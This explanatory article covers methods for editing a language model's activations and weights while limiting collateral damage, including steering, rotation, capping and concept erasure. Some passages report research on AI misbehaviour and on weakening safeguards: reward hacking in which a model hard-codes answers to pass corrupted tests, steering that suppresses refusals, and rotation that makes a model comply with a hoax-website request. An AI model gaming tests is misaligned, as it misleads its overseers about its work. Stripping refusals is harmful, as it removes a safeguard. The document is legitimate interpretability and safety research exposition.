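# Keeping Edits to a Language Model's Internals Close to the Original Computation

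## What it means for an edit to stay close to the original model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. It computes these probabilities using billions of stored numbers, which are set during training. Developers often want to change one behaviour afterwards without repeating the training, for example to correct an outdated fact, stop the model refusing harmless requests, or remove dangerous knowledge. They can alter the stored numbers or the intermediate results that the model computes from them. Either kind of edit tends to change other behaviours too. Many methods limit this side damage by keeping the edited model close to the original everywhere except where the edit has to act.

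### How a language model computes a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "so long and thanks for", for example, an illustrative model in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) assigns probability 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and predicts again, so a small change in one prediction can alter everything that follows.

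The standard architecture, the transformer, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks, commonly called layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, put the usual number of blocks at 12 to 96 or more. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector called a bias, applies a simple non-linear function, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second bias. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

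Each attention layer and MLP reads a token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and so does anything an editor adds. A vector inserted at layer 10 reaches every layer after it.

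### Two measures of changed predictions

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, with lower values indicating better prediction. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives the two tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread its probability equally over four options each time.

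KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. If P is the original model's distribution over next tokens and Q the edited model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln( P(token) / Q(token) ),

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and two different edits change the original prediction as follows.

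| Next token | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| "the" | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| "your" | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.027 | 0.380 |

For edit A, the terms are 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.108 for "all", 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081 for "the", and zero for "your", which sum to 0.027. Edit B keeps the probability of the top token, "all", unchanged but reduces that of "your" from 0.1 to 0.001. The term for "your" is then 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.461, which outweighs the other terms.

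If the actual next word is "all", perplexity on that token rises from 1.43 to 1.67 under edit A and does not change under edit B, even though B has a much larger KL divergence. This is because perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping P and Q lowers edit B's score from 0.380 to 0.116, because the formula then gives little weight to a token that the edited model hardly ever produces. KL divergence on inputs or tokens that an edit was not meant to affect is called off-target KL.

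### Three kinds of edit

An activation edit changes a model's hidden state while it runs, without changing its weights. For example, an editor can add a fixed vector d, called a steering vector, to the residual stream h at some layer, so that h becomes h + d. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists this linear addition as the most popular way to steer a model. A standard way to find d is to run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding d strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting d weakens it.

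A weight edit, or model patch, is a small, targeted change to stored weights that turns a matrix W into W + D. The change D often has a very simple structure. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors to decide how to alter individual attention heads and MLP neurons, and each alteration has the form D = s · u kᵀ. The vector k determines which inputs trigger the edit, u is the direction in which the output moves, and s sets the strength. For an input z, the output shifts by s(k·z)u, so an input at right angles to k produces no shift.

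Unlearning usually works by further training the model to do badly on a forget set (the data whose influence should be removed), while a second term in the training objective keeps its behaviour steady on a retain set. This also changes the weights, but the optimiser determines the change D during training instead of the developer specifying it in advance, and D can spread over the whole network.

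### When activation edits and weight edits coincide

The distinction between activation edits and weight edits is partly one of bookkeeping. Take a linear layer with weights W and bias b, which turns an input z into the output x = Wz + b. Let an activation edit multiply that output by I + A, where I is the identity matrix, and then add a vector d:

(I + A)x + d = (W + AW)z + (b + Ab + d).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with weights W + AW and bias b + Ab + d. An editor can store these new values once and run the model as usual, with exactly the same result. The edit does nothing when A and d are zero. It is close to identity when they have little effect on the activations that actually occur, meaning it leaves activations or outputs nearly the same as in the unedited model, at least on inputs it was not meant to affect.

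Setting A = −uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector, deletes the part of the output along u. For example, if the output is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Setting the first row of W and the first entry of b to zero has the same effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use this operation to suppress refusals. They apply it to every matrix that writes into the residual stream, because editing one layer would remove only that layer's contribution.

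A plain steering vector is the case A = 0, which leaves the weights unchanged and makes the bias b + d. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot go into the weights. This is true of W alone, because Dz is zero whenever z is zero, so no matrix D can produce the same non-zero shift for every input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the offset in the bias, which reproduces it exactly. Some models have no bias at the relevant place, so the editor has to add one. The equivalence also requires the edit to act at every token with constant strength, so no fixed bias can match a steering vector that is applied only for certain prompts.

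In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) show when an activation edit that follows the gradient of a probe can be folded into a layer. The probe is a function f that scores how strongly an activation x expresses some concept, and the edit moves x to x + α∇f(x), where α sets the strength. If f is quadratic, its gradient has the form 2Px + p, so the edit multiplies x by I + 2αP and adds αp, and it can be folded into the layer. Conversely, if the edit has this affine form (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), the second derivatives of f must be constant, so f has degree at most two. For any other f, the edit can't be folded in and has to be computed at every token.

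Zhu and Khalili also keep P simple by building it from two matrices with only 4, 8 or 16 columns each, in models whose activations may have 4,096 dimensions. With eight columns, the matrix part of the edit depends on at most 16 directions of the input.

Every weight edit is also an activation edit whose size depends on the input. Changing W by D and b by d shifts the layer's output by Dz + d, where z is the layer's input. A steering vector shifts the output by the same amount for every input, while a weight edit can shift it a lot for some inputs and not at all for others. Much of the work on protecting unrelated inputs relies on being able to vary the shift in this way.

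### One problem, two ways to write it

Whatever form the edit takes, its author wants to reach a target behaviour while keeping the distance from the original model small. Let e be the edit, T(e) a measure of how far the edited model falls short of the target, and C(e) the distance from the original. One can charge for distance,

minimise T(e) + λ · C(e),

or forbid too much of it,

minimise T(e) subject to C(e) ≤ ε.

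The penalty form subtracts λ times the distance from the edit's gain towards the target, while the hard limit allows any edit whose distance is at most ε. In simple cases, each λ has a matching ε that gives the same edit. With λ and ε fixed, however, the two forms respond differently when the gain changes. Suppose an edit of length m gains g · m towards the target and the distance term is m²/2. The best penalised edit has length g/λ, so doubling g doubles its length. Under a hard limit, the length stays at the largest value ε allows, however large g becomes.

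Sun and colleagues penalise the strength of each edit. Each component (an attention head or neuron) gets a score g between −1 and 1 for how well its average output lines up with the steering vector. The method maximises the sum of score times edit strength, minus the penalty. The penalty is scaled by λ and mixes the absolute values of the strengths, with share α, and their squares, with share 1 − α. The best strength for each component is zero if |g| is below λα, and otherwise has the sign of g and the size (|g| − λα) / (λ(1 − α)). With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component scoring 0.5 gets an edit of strength 1.5, and one scoring 0.1 is left unchanged.

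Neither formula specifies which distance to use, on which inputs to measure it, or how large it may become. Sun and colleagues penalize the size of the edits themselves, which can be measured without test inputs. For some of their edits, Glass and colleagues used KL divergence on benign prompts, a distance that is defined only for a given set of prompts. Other options include limits on the length of an added vector and distances based on Fisher information, which approximates KL divergence for small changes. The limit can rarely be derived from theory, so developers usually try several values and test what the model can still do. Sometimes they compare the results with a capability budget, the largest loss on chosen benchmarks that they will accept.

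### Why closeness helps, and what it leaves out

One reason to stay close is that the directions a model uses for its features overlap. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a layer with three neurons, which can represent three features at right angles to each other but must make a fourth overlap with some of them. Real models are far more crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and dozens of such layers write into the same stream. Suppose a later layer detects a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with a vector v. An edit that adds a vector d to the stream changes that product by v·d, even if the feature is unrelated to the edit, and making d shorter reduces the change.

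The layers after an edit learned to process the activations that the original model produces. Xu and colleagues base their account of steering on this, assuming that normal activations lie on or near a low-dimensional region and that the rest of the network handles an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. To test this, they scaled weight changes and steering vectors up and down in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured how much the model leaned towards a target concept and, separately, its competence, using the total probability of two reference answers that express opposite sides of the concept. Competence was generally highest near zero edit strength and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction, with similar curves for the different kinds of edit.

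That pattern is good evidence that large edits degrade the model, but weaker evidence for the region itself. The formula derived from the assumption fits the curves closely, but it has several adjustable constants, and another mechanism with a smooth peak near zero could fit about as well. Two reference answers are also a narrow test of competence.

Developers want the model to keep its abilities, and closeness is only a proxy for that. A small change in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a large one in another direction, and a small KL divergence on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a small one on other prompts. Too tight a limit can also keep an edit from working. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the change in activation that occurs naturally when a model switches tasks. Vectors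 of that natural size had almost no effect. Those that worked were 77 times the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model, so a limit set at the natural scale would have ruled them all out.

Collateral damage is any unintended change in ability or behaviour that an edit causes. One form is collapse, where the edited model answers ordinary prompts with gibberish, such as "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", an example from Xu and colleagues. Another is hidden loss, where the model still writes fluently and keeps its benchmark scores but has lost an ability they don't test.

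## Limiting the size, angle and reach of activation edits

Someone editing a model's activations can stay close to the original computation by limiting the length of the vector they add, the angle through which it turns the residual stream, and the tokens or prompts on which it acts. Each limit takes only a few vector operations while the model runs.

### Contrastive activation addition

Much of this work starts from contrastive activation addition, which applies the usual difference of averages to matched pairs of examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other showing its opposite. They appended each answer letter in turn to the question, ran the model on both versions and recorded the residual stream h at the answer letter.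 The steering vector d is the average difference over n questions:

d = (1/n) Σ [ h(question + answer showing the behaviour) − h(question + opposite answer) ].

The two versions of a question differ by a single letter, so its topic and wording largely cancel out. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise that one pair would leave.

During generation, the researchers added a multiple of d at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. If v is the unit vector in the direction of d, the edit is

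h → h + a·v,

where a is the length of the added vector, with a minus sign to weaken the behaviour.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding d once raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, the one that accepts changes from the developers, from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect. Adding it changed the corresponding probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it changed it to 0.56. GPT-4 and human readers both rated free-form answers worse at larger multiples, so the team kept to a narrow range. They found no significant effect on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, but they sampled only ten questions per subject, too few to reveal a small loss.

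### Relative dose

The number a is hard to interpret on its own because the length of the residual stream varies widely. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that it tends to grow from layer to layer, so a vector that overwhelms an early layer may have little effect on a late one. A better measure for comparing layers is the relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, similarly scaled their steering strength to the mean length of the stream in each language.

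The "typical" length depends on which tokens are averaged. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much the length varies between tokens three quarters of the way through several models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 11% of the mean for generated tokens but 479% for all prompt tokens, largely because the first token of a prompt has an exceptionally long state. Including that token in the average would make every dose look much smaller than it is.

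Even a fixed relative dose has different effects on different states, because adding a vector changes both length and direction. Let r be the length of h and c the cosine of the angle between h and v. After the edit,

new length = √(r² + 2arc + a²), and new cosine = (rc + a) / new length.

For a relative dose of 0.5, these formulas give the following results.

| Cosine before | Cosine after | Length after |
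|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.87r |
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.12r |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.32r |

Adding the same vector shortens one state by an eighth and lengthens another by a third. Small doses have a negligible effect on length. For example, a dose of 0.1 at right angles to the state turns it by almost six degrees but lengthens it by only 0.5%.

### Rotating the state

Several methods control length and angle separately. To write them down, split the state into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

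h = r( c·v + √(1 − c²)·u ),

where u is another unit vector. The part along u contains everything in the state apart from its component along the concept direction.

The simplest alternative to addition is to add the vector and then rescale the result to its original length:

h → r(h + a·v) / ‖h + a·v‖.

This fixes the length, but the final cosine still depends on where each token started. Spherical steering gives every token the same target cosine t and keeps the length at r:

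h → r( t·v + √(1 − t²)·u ).

Aparin and Gaintseva generalised this with a norm factor b, which multiplies the whole right-hand side. They also worked out how much plain addition each token needs to reach the same cosine without any rescaling:

a = r( t√(1 − c²)/√(1 − t²) − c ).

Suppose a state of length r starts perpendicular to v, and the target cosine with v is 0.7. Three ways of reaching that target give different results.

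| Edit | Part along v | Rest of the state | Total length | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, b = 1 | 0.70r | 0.71r | r | 0.76r |
| Rotation, b = 1.2 | 0.84r | 0.86r | 1.20r | 0.85r |
| Plain addition | 0.98r | r | 1.40r | 0.98r |

Putting the concept in while keeping the state's length fixed shrinks the rest of the state to 0.71r. With b = 1.2, the rest shrinks only to 0.86r. Addition leaves the rest unchanged but makes the whole state 40% longer.

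Vu and Nguyen's angular steering avoids the shrinkage in another way. It uses one fixed plane, spanned by v and a second direction w at right angles to it. If p is the part of h that lies in this plane, the edit turns p to a chosen angle θ and leaves everything outside the plane alone:

h → h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ·v + sin θ·w).

The angle can take any value, so an editor can adjust the model's behavior by changing it. When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create a hoax website, it refused at 20°, described a fictional example with caveats at 100° and complied more directly at 200°. At 300° it declined but offered to build a responsible website instead. Leaving the other directions unchanged limits how strongly the concept can dominate. If a state has length 10 and its part in the plane has length 3, no rotation can raise its cosine with v above 0.3.

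### Whether the length should stay the same

Vu and Nguyen argue from the architecture that edits should preserve an activation's length. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, a normalisation step before each attention layer and MLP divides the input by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling the length of the activation h therefore does not change what the next layer computes from it. They conclude that direction carries the information, and that rotation is the natural way to edit activations.

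Aparin and Gaintseva tested this reasoning on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each of the 28 pairs of model and dataset, they trained linear probes (classifiers that use a weighted sum of their inputs) to recognise the concept from the full activations, from activations rescaled to length one, and from the length alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes trained on length alone were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the sentiment probe for short film reviews scored 92.0% on full activations, 92.5% on rescaled ones and 45.2% on length.

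This supports the first half of the argument, that a linear probe can detect these concepts from the direction of the state and gains almost nothing from its length. But the length could still affect the computation without encoding the concept, so the result doesn't show that an edit should preserve the length.

To test that separately, Aparin and Gaintseva steered each model at every generated token, using one layer three quarters of the way through the network. They held the target cosine fixed and varied only b. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unedited model's, and the change in the target behaviour's score in percentage points.

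| Target cosine | Perplexity, b = 1 | Perplexity, b = 1.2 | Behaviour, b = 1 | Behaviour, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the state by a fifth (b = 1.2) cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and slightly improved the behaviour score. This was the longest setting tested, and it had the lowest perplexity in every run at that cosine, so an even longer state might have done better. Keeping the length exactly the same is therefore the wrong rule for strong edits of this kind.

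The practical benefit is smaller than the factor of 1.8 suggests. A model whose perplexity is 83.5 times its normal value is badly damaged, and it also showed less of the target behaviour than it did at a cosine of 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 delivers most of the achievable gain, and the choice of b hardly mattered there, so an editor who keeps the angle moderate gets much the same result whether or not the edit preserves the length.

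The experiment also shows that distance in activation space can be a misleading measure of harm, since among the edits compared here, those that moved the state least did the most damage. For a state at right angles to v and a target of 0.7, setting b to 0.9 moves the state by 0.72r, less than either rotation in the earlier table. Yet perplexity at b = 0.9 rose to 262.5 times normal, the worst result of all.

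Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as capacity, so that a longer state has room for the concept as well as everything else. This is hard to take literally, because the next layer receives the same normalised input whatever b is. Length does matter when that layer adds its output back to the stream, because the same output turns a longer state less. Another possible explanation, then, is that later layers turn a longer state less when they respond badly to an unusual input. The published experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

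Other comparisons in the same work show that perplexity depends on more than length. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at every token, rescaling the result to its original length barely changed perplexity. A rule that turned every token by the same angle also preserved length, but did far worse at high strengths. Tilting the part of the state at right angles to v by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), while holding length and cosine with v fixed, raised perplexity by about a further 22%.

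Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the residual stream itself, at a single layer, whereas Vu and Nguyen prefer to rotate the normalised input of each attention layer and MLP. Editing a normalised input doesn't directly change the stream's length, so b may not have the same effect on later layers in Vu and Nguyen's version of angular steering.

### Steering fewer tokens

Contrastive activation addition acts on every generated token, which may not be necessary. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested a crude limit on an edit's reach, deciding at random for each token whether to add the vector. They took their vectors from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic text. Steering towards fear or sadness required about 70% of the tokens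 to keep three quarters of the effect.

In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose as the share of steered tokens increased, so skipping tokens protected fluency. Part of this benefit is lost in practice because the best strength per token was higher when fewer tokens were steered. Eshraghi and colleagues also combined every method with length preservation, a limit on activation values and a penalty on repeated words. Without these additions, steering every token could affect fluency differently.

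### Activation capping

A random choice ignores whether a token needs the edit. Activation capping looks at the state first and changes it only if its projection on some direction has crossed a threshold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced the method to stop chat models from sliding into other characters. According to Anthropic, the work came out of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes. The axis in the title is a direction v that runs from the model's average state while playing other roles to its average state as the default assistant. With a threshold τ, the edit is

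h → h − min(h·v − τ, 0)·v.

If τ is 5 and a token's projection h·v is 3, the edit adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, the edit leaves it unchanged. Despite its name, the formula sets a minimum, and replacing min with max would turn it into a cap.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 responses in which models acted either as the assistant or in some other role. They tried several percentiles of the projections and settled on the 25th. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped eight neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by assigning the model a harmful persona, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. They reported no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings scored slightly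 higher than the unedited model.

That measured loss in performance is probably a little too low. Lu and colleagues chose the best layers and threshold using results on the same benchmarks, and they compared settings by adding the four score changes together, so a gain on one test could hide a loss on another. Capping may also alter many normal responses. The 25th percentile of the mixed data is close to the projection of an average assistant response, so if assistant responses are spread evenly around their average, the edit changes about half of them.

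The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues repeated the measurements on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and found that the average default state lay above the English threshold in English but below it in the other 30. In those languages, the cap would alter ordinary answers even when the model hadn't drifted, and the shift would be largest in languages with little text on the web. The direction of the axis also differs, and its cosine with the English axis ranges from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues didn't apply the cap in these languages, so the harm to the answers is unmeasured. The four benchmarks used by Lu and colleagues couldn't have detected it because they are in English.

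### How small a capped edit is

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared capping with plain addition and measured the size of both. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The team gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass. They also gave it the uncorrupted versions, to check that it could still program. From earlier transcripts they extracted a direction v that points from declining to cheat towards cheating, and placed an upper limit on the projection:

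h → h − max(0, h·v − τ)·v.

Each figure below comes from 60 attempts.

| Edit | Cheated | Solved uncorrupted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Addition, a = −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Addition, a = −6 | 0% | 77% |

Both methods nearly eliminated cheating. The 90% confidence interval for the unedited model's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, so the differences in the last column are weak evidence of a real effect. Simply adding a vector that the team had found by optimisation gave the best overall result, with no cheating and 82% of tasks solved.

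The case for capping therefore rests on the size of the edit. Meek and colleagues measured this with the Mahalanobis length, which scales a displacement by how much activations normally vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the unedited activations, a displacement δ has length

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ).

A step of a given size counts as longer when activations vary less along its direction. The average length covers all tokens, including those the cap left unchanged, which count as zero.

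Suppose three tokens have projections of −10, −6 and 1. A cap at −8 shifts them by 0, 2 and 9, an average of 3.7, while addition with a = −6 shifts each by 6. A cap at −16 shifts them by 6, 10 and 17, an average of 11. Whether capping changes activations less than addition therefore depends on how many tokens exceed the threshold, and by how much. Meek and colleagues report that their capped edits perturbed activations less than uniform addition did, but they measured this on only five attempts per setting.

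They hoped that smaller and rarer edits would be less likely to push the model outside its normal range of activations. Their solve rates don't show whether this was true. The side effects of strong edits were easier to see when they tried to reduce cheating in ordinary text. They had to choose new thresholds there because the activations were distributed differently. Their most effective addition reduced cheating from 42% to 6% of answers, but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%.

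### Deciding by prompt

Conditional steering makes one decision for the whole response. In the version that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, the system compares the model's state on the prompt with a stored condition direction k. If the cosine between them exceeds a threshold, it adds a fixed vector throughout the response:

h → h + g·a·v, where g = 1 if cos(h_prompt, k) > θ, and g = 0 otherwise.

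When g is zero, the model runs exactly as before, so the edit affects unrelated prompts only when the detector fires on them by mistake. If the detector fires on 2% of unrelated prompts and the edit causes an off-target KL of 0.5 on those, the average over all unrelated prompts is 0.01. The users who sent that 2% still get the edit at full strength.

Vu and Nguyen have a similar option for rotation, called adaptive angular steering, which rotates only activations that already align with the target feature. Because it checks each activation separately, it can edit part of a response and leave the rest unchanged.

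### In-Distribution Steering

A threshold determines when an edit acts, but the strength still has to come from somewhere. In-Distribution Steering sets it from the range of states that the model produces when it shows the desired behaviour naturally. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, gathered prompts on which the model already behaved as they wanted and recorded its activations. They compressed these to the few directions with the most variation, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance of each activation from the centre of the group. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the group falls. For each token and layer, the method then uses the largest strength that stays inside the limit:

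maximise a subject to distance(h + a·d) ≤ ε.

The squared distance is a quadratic function of a, so the quadratic formula gives the answer. If no strength brings the state inside the limit, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

In one dimension, suppose the desired states centre on 6 and ε allows a distance of 2. The method always uses the whole allowance, so a state at 3 moves 5 units to 8, past the centre to the far edge of the allowed range. A state at 9 moves back 1 unit, also to 8. The constraint is also defined by states that show the target behaviour, which may be far from the original state. In-Distribution Steering is meant to keep the edited state plausible, which is a weaker aim than keeping it close to the original.

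Vogels and colleagues compared their method with contrastive activation addition on three free-text tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method corrected an average of 64% of the answers that had lacked the desired behaviour, at a perplexity of 4.60. Addition with a multiplier of 1 corrected 33%, at a perplexity of 4.13. On the other five models, their method also corrected more answers at somewhat higher perplexity. They tested addition with only two fixed multipliers, 1 and 1.5, so a carefully tuned one might narrow the gap. They also compared the steering methods only with each other, so the results do not show how far perplexity rose above that of the unedited model.

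MERA, a third method in the comparison, shows how capping can fail. As Vogels and colleagues implemented it, MERA adds just enough of d to raise the state's projection to a fixed level, which is the same operation as Lu and colleagues' minimum. On the refusal task, it raised perplexity to 18.1 in Gemma-2-2B and 27.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7.9 and 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. One response in Gemma-2-2B broke down into fragments such as "\*\*here\*\* \*\*for the\*\*". Vogels and colleagues had calibrated the level on a dataset of spam text messages and then used it for every task. Acting only when a projection is below a threshold doesn't protect the model if the threshold is too high, because the edit then applies constantly and too strongly.

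In-Distribution Steering compresses activations to directions that account for only 40% of their variation, so a steered state can satisfy the limit and still be highly unusual in the discarded directions. Keeping more directions didn't help in the tests on Gemma-2-2B, where performance was best with 30% to 42% of the variation retained. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a distribution in many dimensions.

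### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Sometimes the aim is to remove a concept from the activations altogether, for example so that a model screening job applications can't use the applicant's gender. Deleting the component along a steering vector does this crudely, and tends to change the activations more than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues worked out the smallest sufficient edit in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. If x is an activation, z the concept's label and r(x) the edited activation, the objective is to

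minimise E‖r(x) − x‖², subject to no linear predictor of z from r(x) doing better than a constant guess.

The constraint sounds hard to check, since there are infinitely many linear predictors. Belrose and colleagues proved that it holds exactly when the edited activations have the same average for every value of the concept. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. The best affine edit is then

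r(x) = x − δ · [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ] / [ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ].

The fraction estimates how much of the concept is present in x, giving more weight to directions with little unrelated variation. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 25, and the two groups' averages differ by 2 in each. Deleting the component of x − μ along δ moves an activation by an expected squared distance of 14.5. LEACE makes the two averages equal with an expected squared distance of 6.9, because it relies mostly on the lower-variance first coordinate. Since the edit is affine, a developer can fold it into the weights and bias of a neighbouring linear layer.

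The guarantee covers only linear predictors. For example, suppose a single coordinate is 1 or −1 for one group and 3 or −3 for the other, with equal probability in each case. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear predictor can tell the groups apart. A predictor that takes the absolute value separates them perfectly, and a transformer's later MLPs are non-linear, so the model may still be able to use the concept. The guarantee also applies only to data with the same averages and covariances as the sample. If most of the nurses in that sample are women, part of the difference δ will reflect occupation, and erasing gender will also change how the model represents jobs.

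The smallest change in activations may not produce the smallest change in behaviour. LEACE partly addresses this, because its formula remains optimal when the squared distance weights some directions more heavily than others, for instance by their average effect on the model's predictions. But the weighting has to be the same for every input, while a real model's sensitivity varies from prompt to prompt.

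## Limiting the change in the model's predictions

A model is more sensitive to some directions in activation space than to others, so two steps of the same length can change its predictions by very different amounts. Researchers who want to limit this change can measure a step by the KL divergence it causes in the predictions rather than by its length. For small steps, one formula approximates that divergence in every direction, so they can calculate the least disruptive edit instead of searching for it.

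### How a small edit changes the predictions

Let z be the vector that the model multiplies by its last matrix, and let w(y) be that matrix's row for token y. The score of y is w(y)·z, so its softmax probability is

P(y) = exp( w(y)·z − A(z) ), where A(z) = ln Σ exp( w(y)·z ).

An edit that moves z to z + m lowers the log-probability of y by A(z + m) − A(z) − w(y)·m. Averaging this over the original probabilities gives the KL divergence exactly:

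KL = A(z + m) − A(z) − w̄·m,

where w̄ is the probability-weighted average of the rows. The gradient of A is w̄, and its matrix of second derivatives is

H = Σ P(y) (w(y) − w̄)(w(y) − w̄)ᵀ.

For small m, A(z + m) is therefore close to A(z) + w̄·m + ½mᵀHm. Substituting this into the formula for KL cancels everything except the last term, so KL ≈ ½mᵀHm. The matrix H is the Fisher information of the softmax function.

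With only two possible tokens, ½mᵀHm equals half the product of their probabilities times the squared change in the gap between their scores. An edit that changes this gap by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 if the tokens were equally likely before the edit, about 25 times the 0.0002 it gives if their probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

An edit d to an earlier state h reaches z only after passing through the later layers. For small d, those layers act on it like a matrix J, the Jacobian, which records how fast each coordinate of z changes with each coordinate of h. Then m ≈ Jd, and

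KL ≈ ½ dᵀGd, where G = JᵀHJ.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls G the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a distance between predictions back to an earlier layer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) argues that two activations that lead to the same predictions are behaviourally equivalent, however far apart they lie, and that a distance based on predictions treats them as equivalent.

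Doubling a small edit quadruples its KL divergence, since the formula has no linear term. Both H and J depend on the prompt, so an edit that barely changes the model's predictions in one sentence may change them a lot in another.

Wang and colleagues found that a small share of directions accounts for most of the sensitivity in real models. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, they calculated G exactly, and the median number of these directions was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, the median was between 3 and 6, although they estimated those figures from only the 50 most sensitive directions.

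### The cheapest edit that reaches a target

Let q be the direction in which the target concept's score rises fastest, so that a small edit d raises the score by qᵀd. The editor wants to

minimise ½ dᵀGd, subject to qᵀd = p.

At the best d, the gradient of the cost, Gd, must be parallel to q. Otherwise the editor could adjust d in some direction that leaves qᵀd unchanged but lowers the cost. So d is a multiple of G⁻¹q, and the constraint sets the multiple:

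d = p · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), at a cost of p² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q).

In an example with two coordinates, G = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and p = 0.1. The predictions are 100 times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, but both coordinates raise the score equally fast.

| Edit | d | Length | Predicted KL |
|---|---|---|---|
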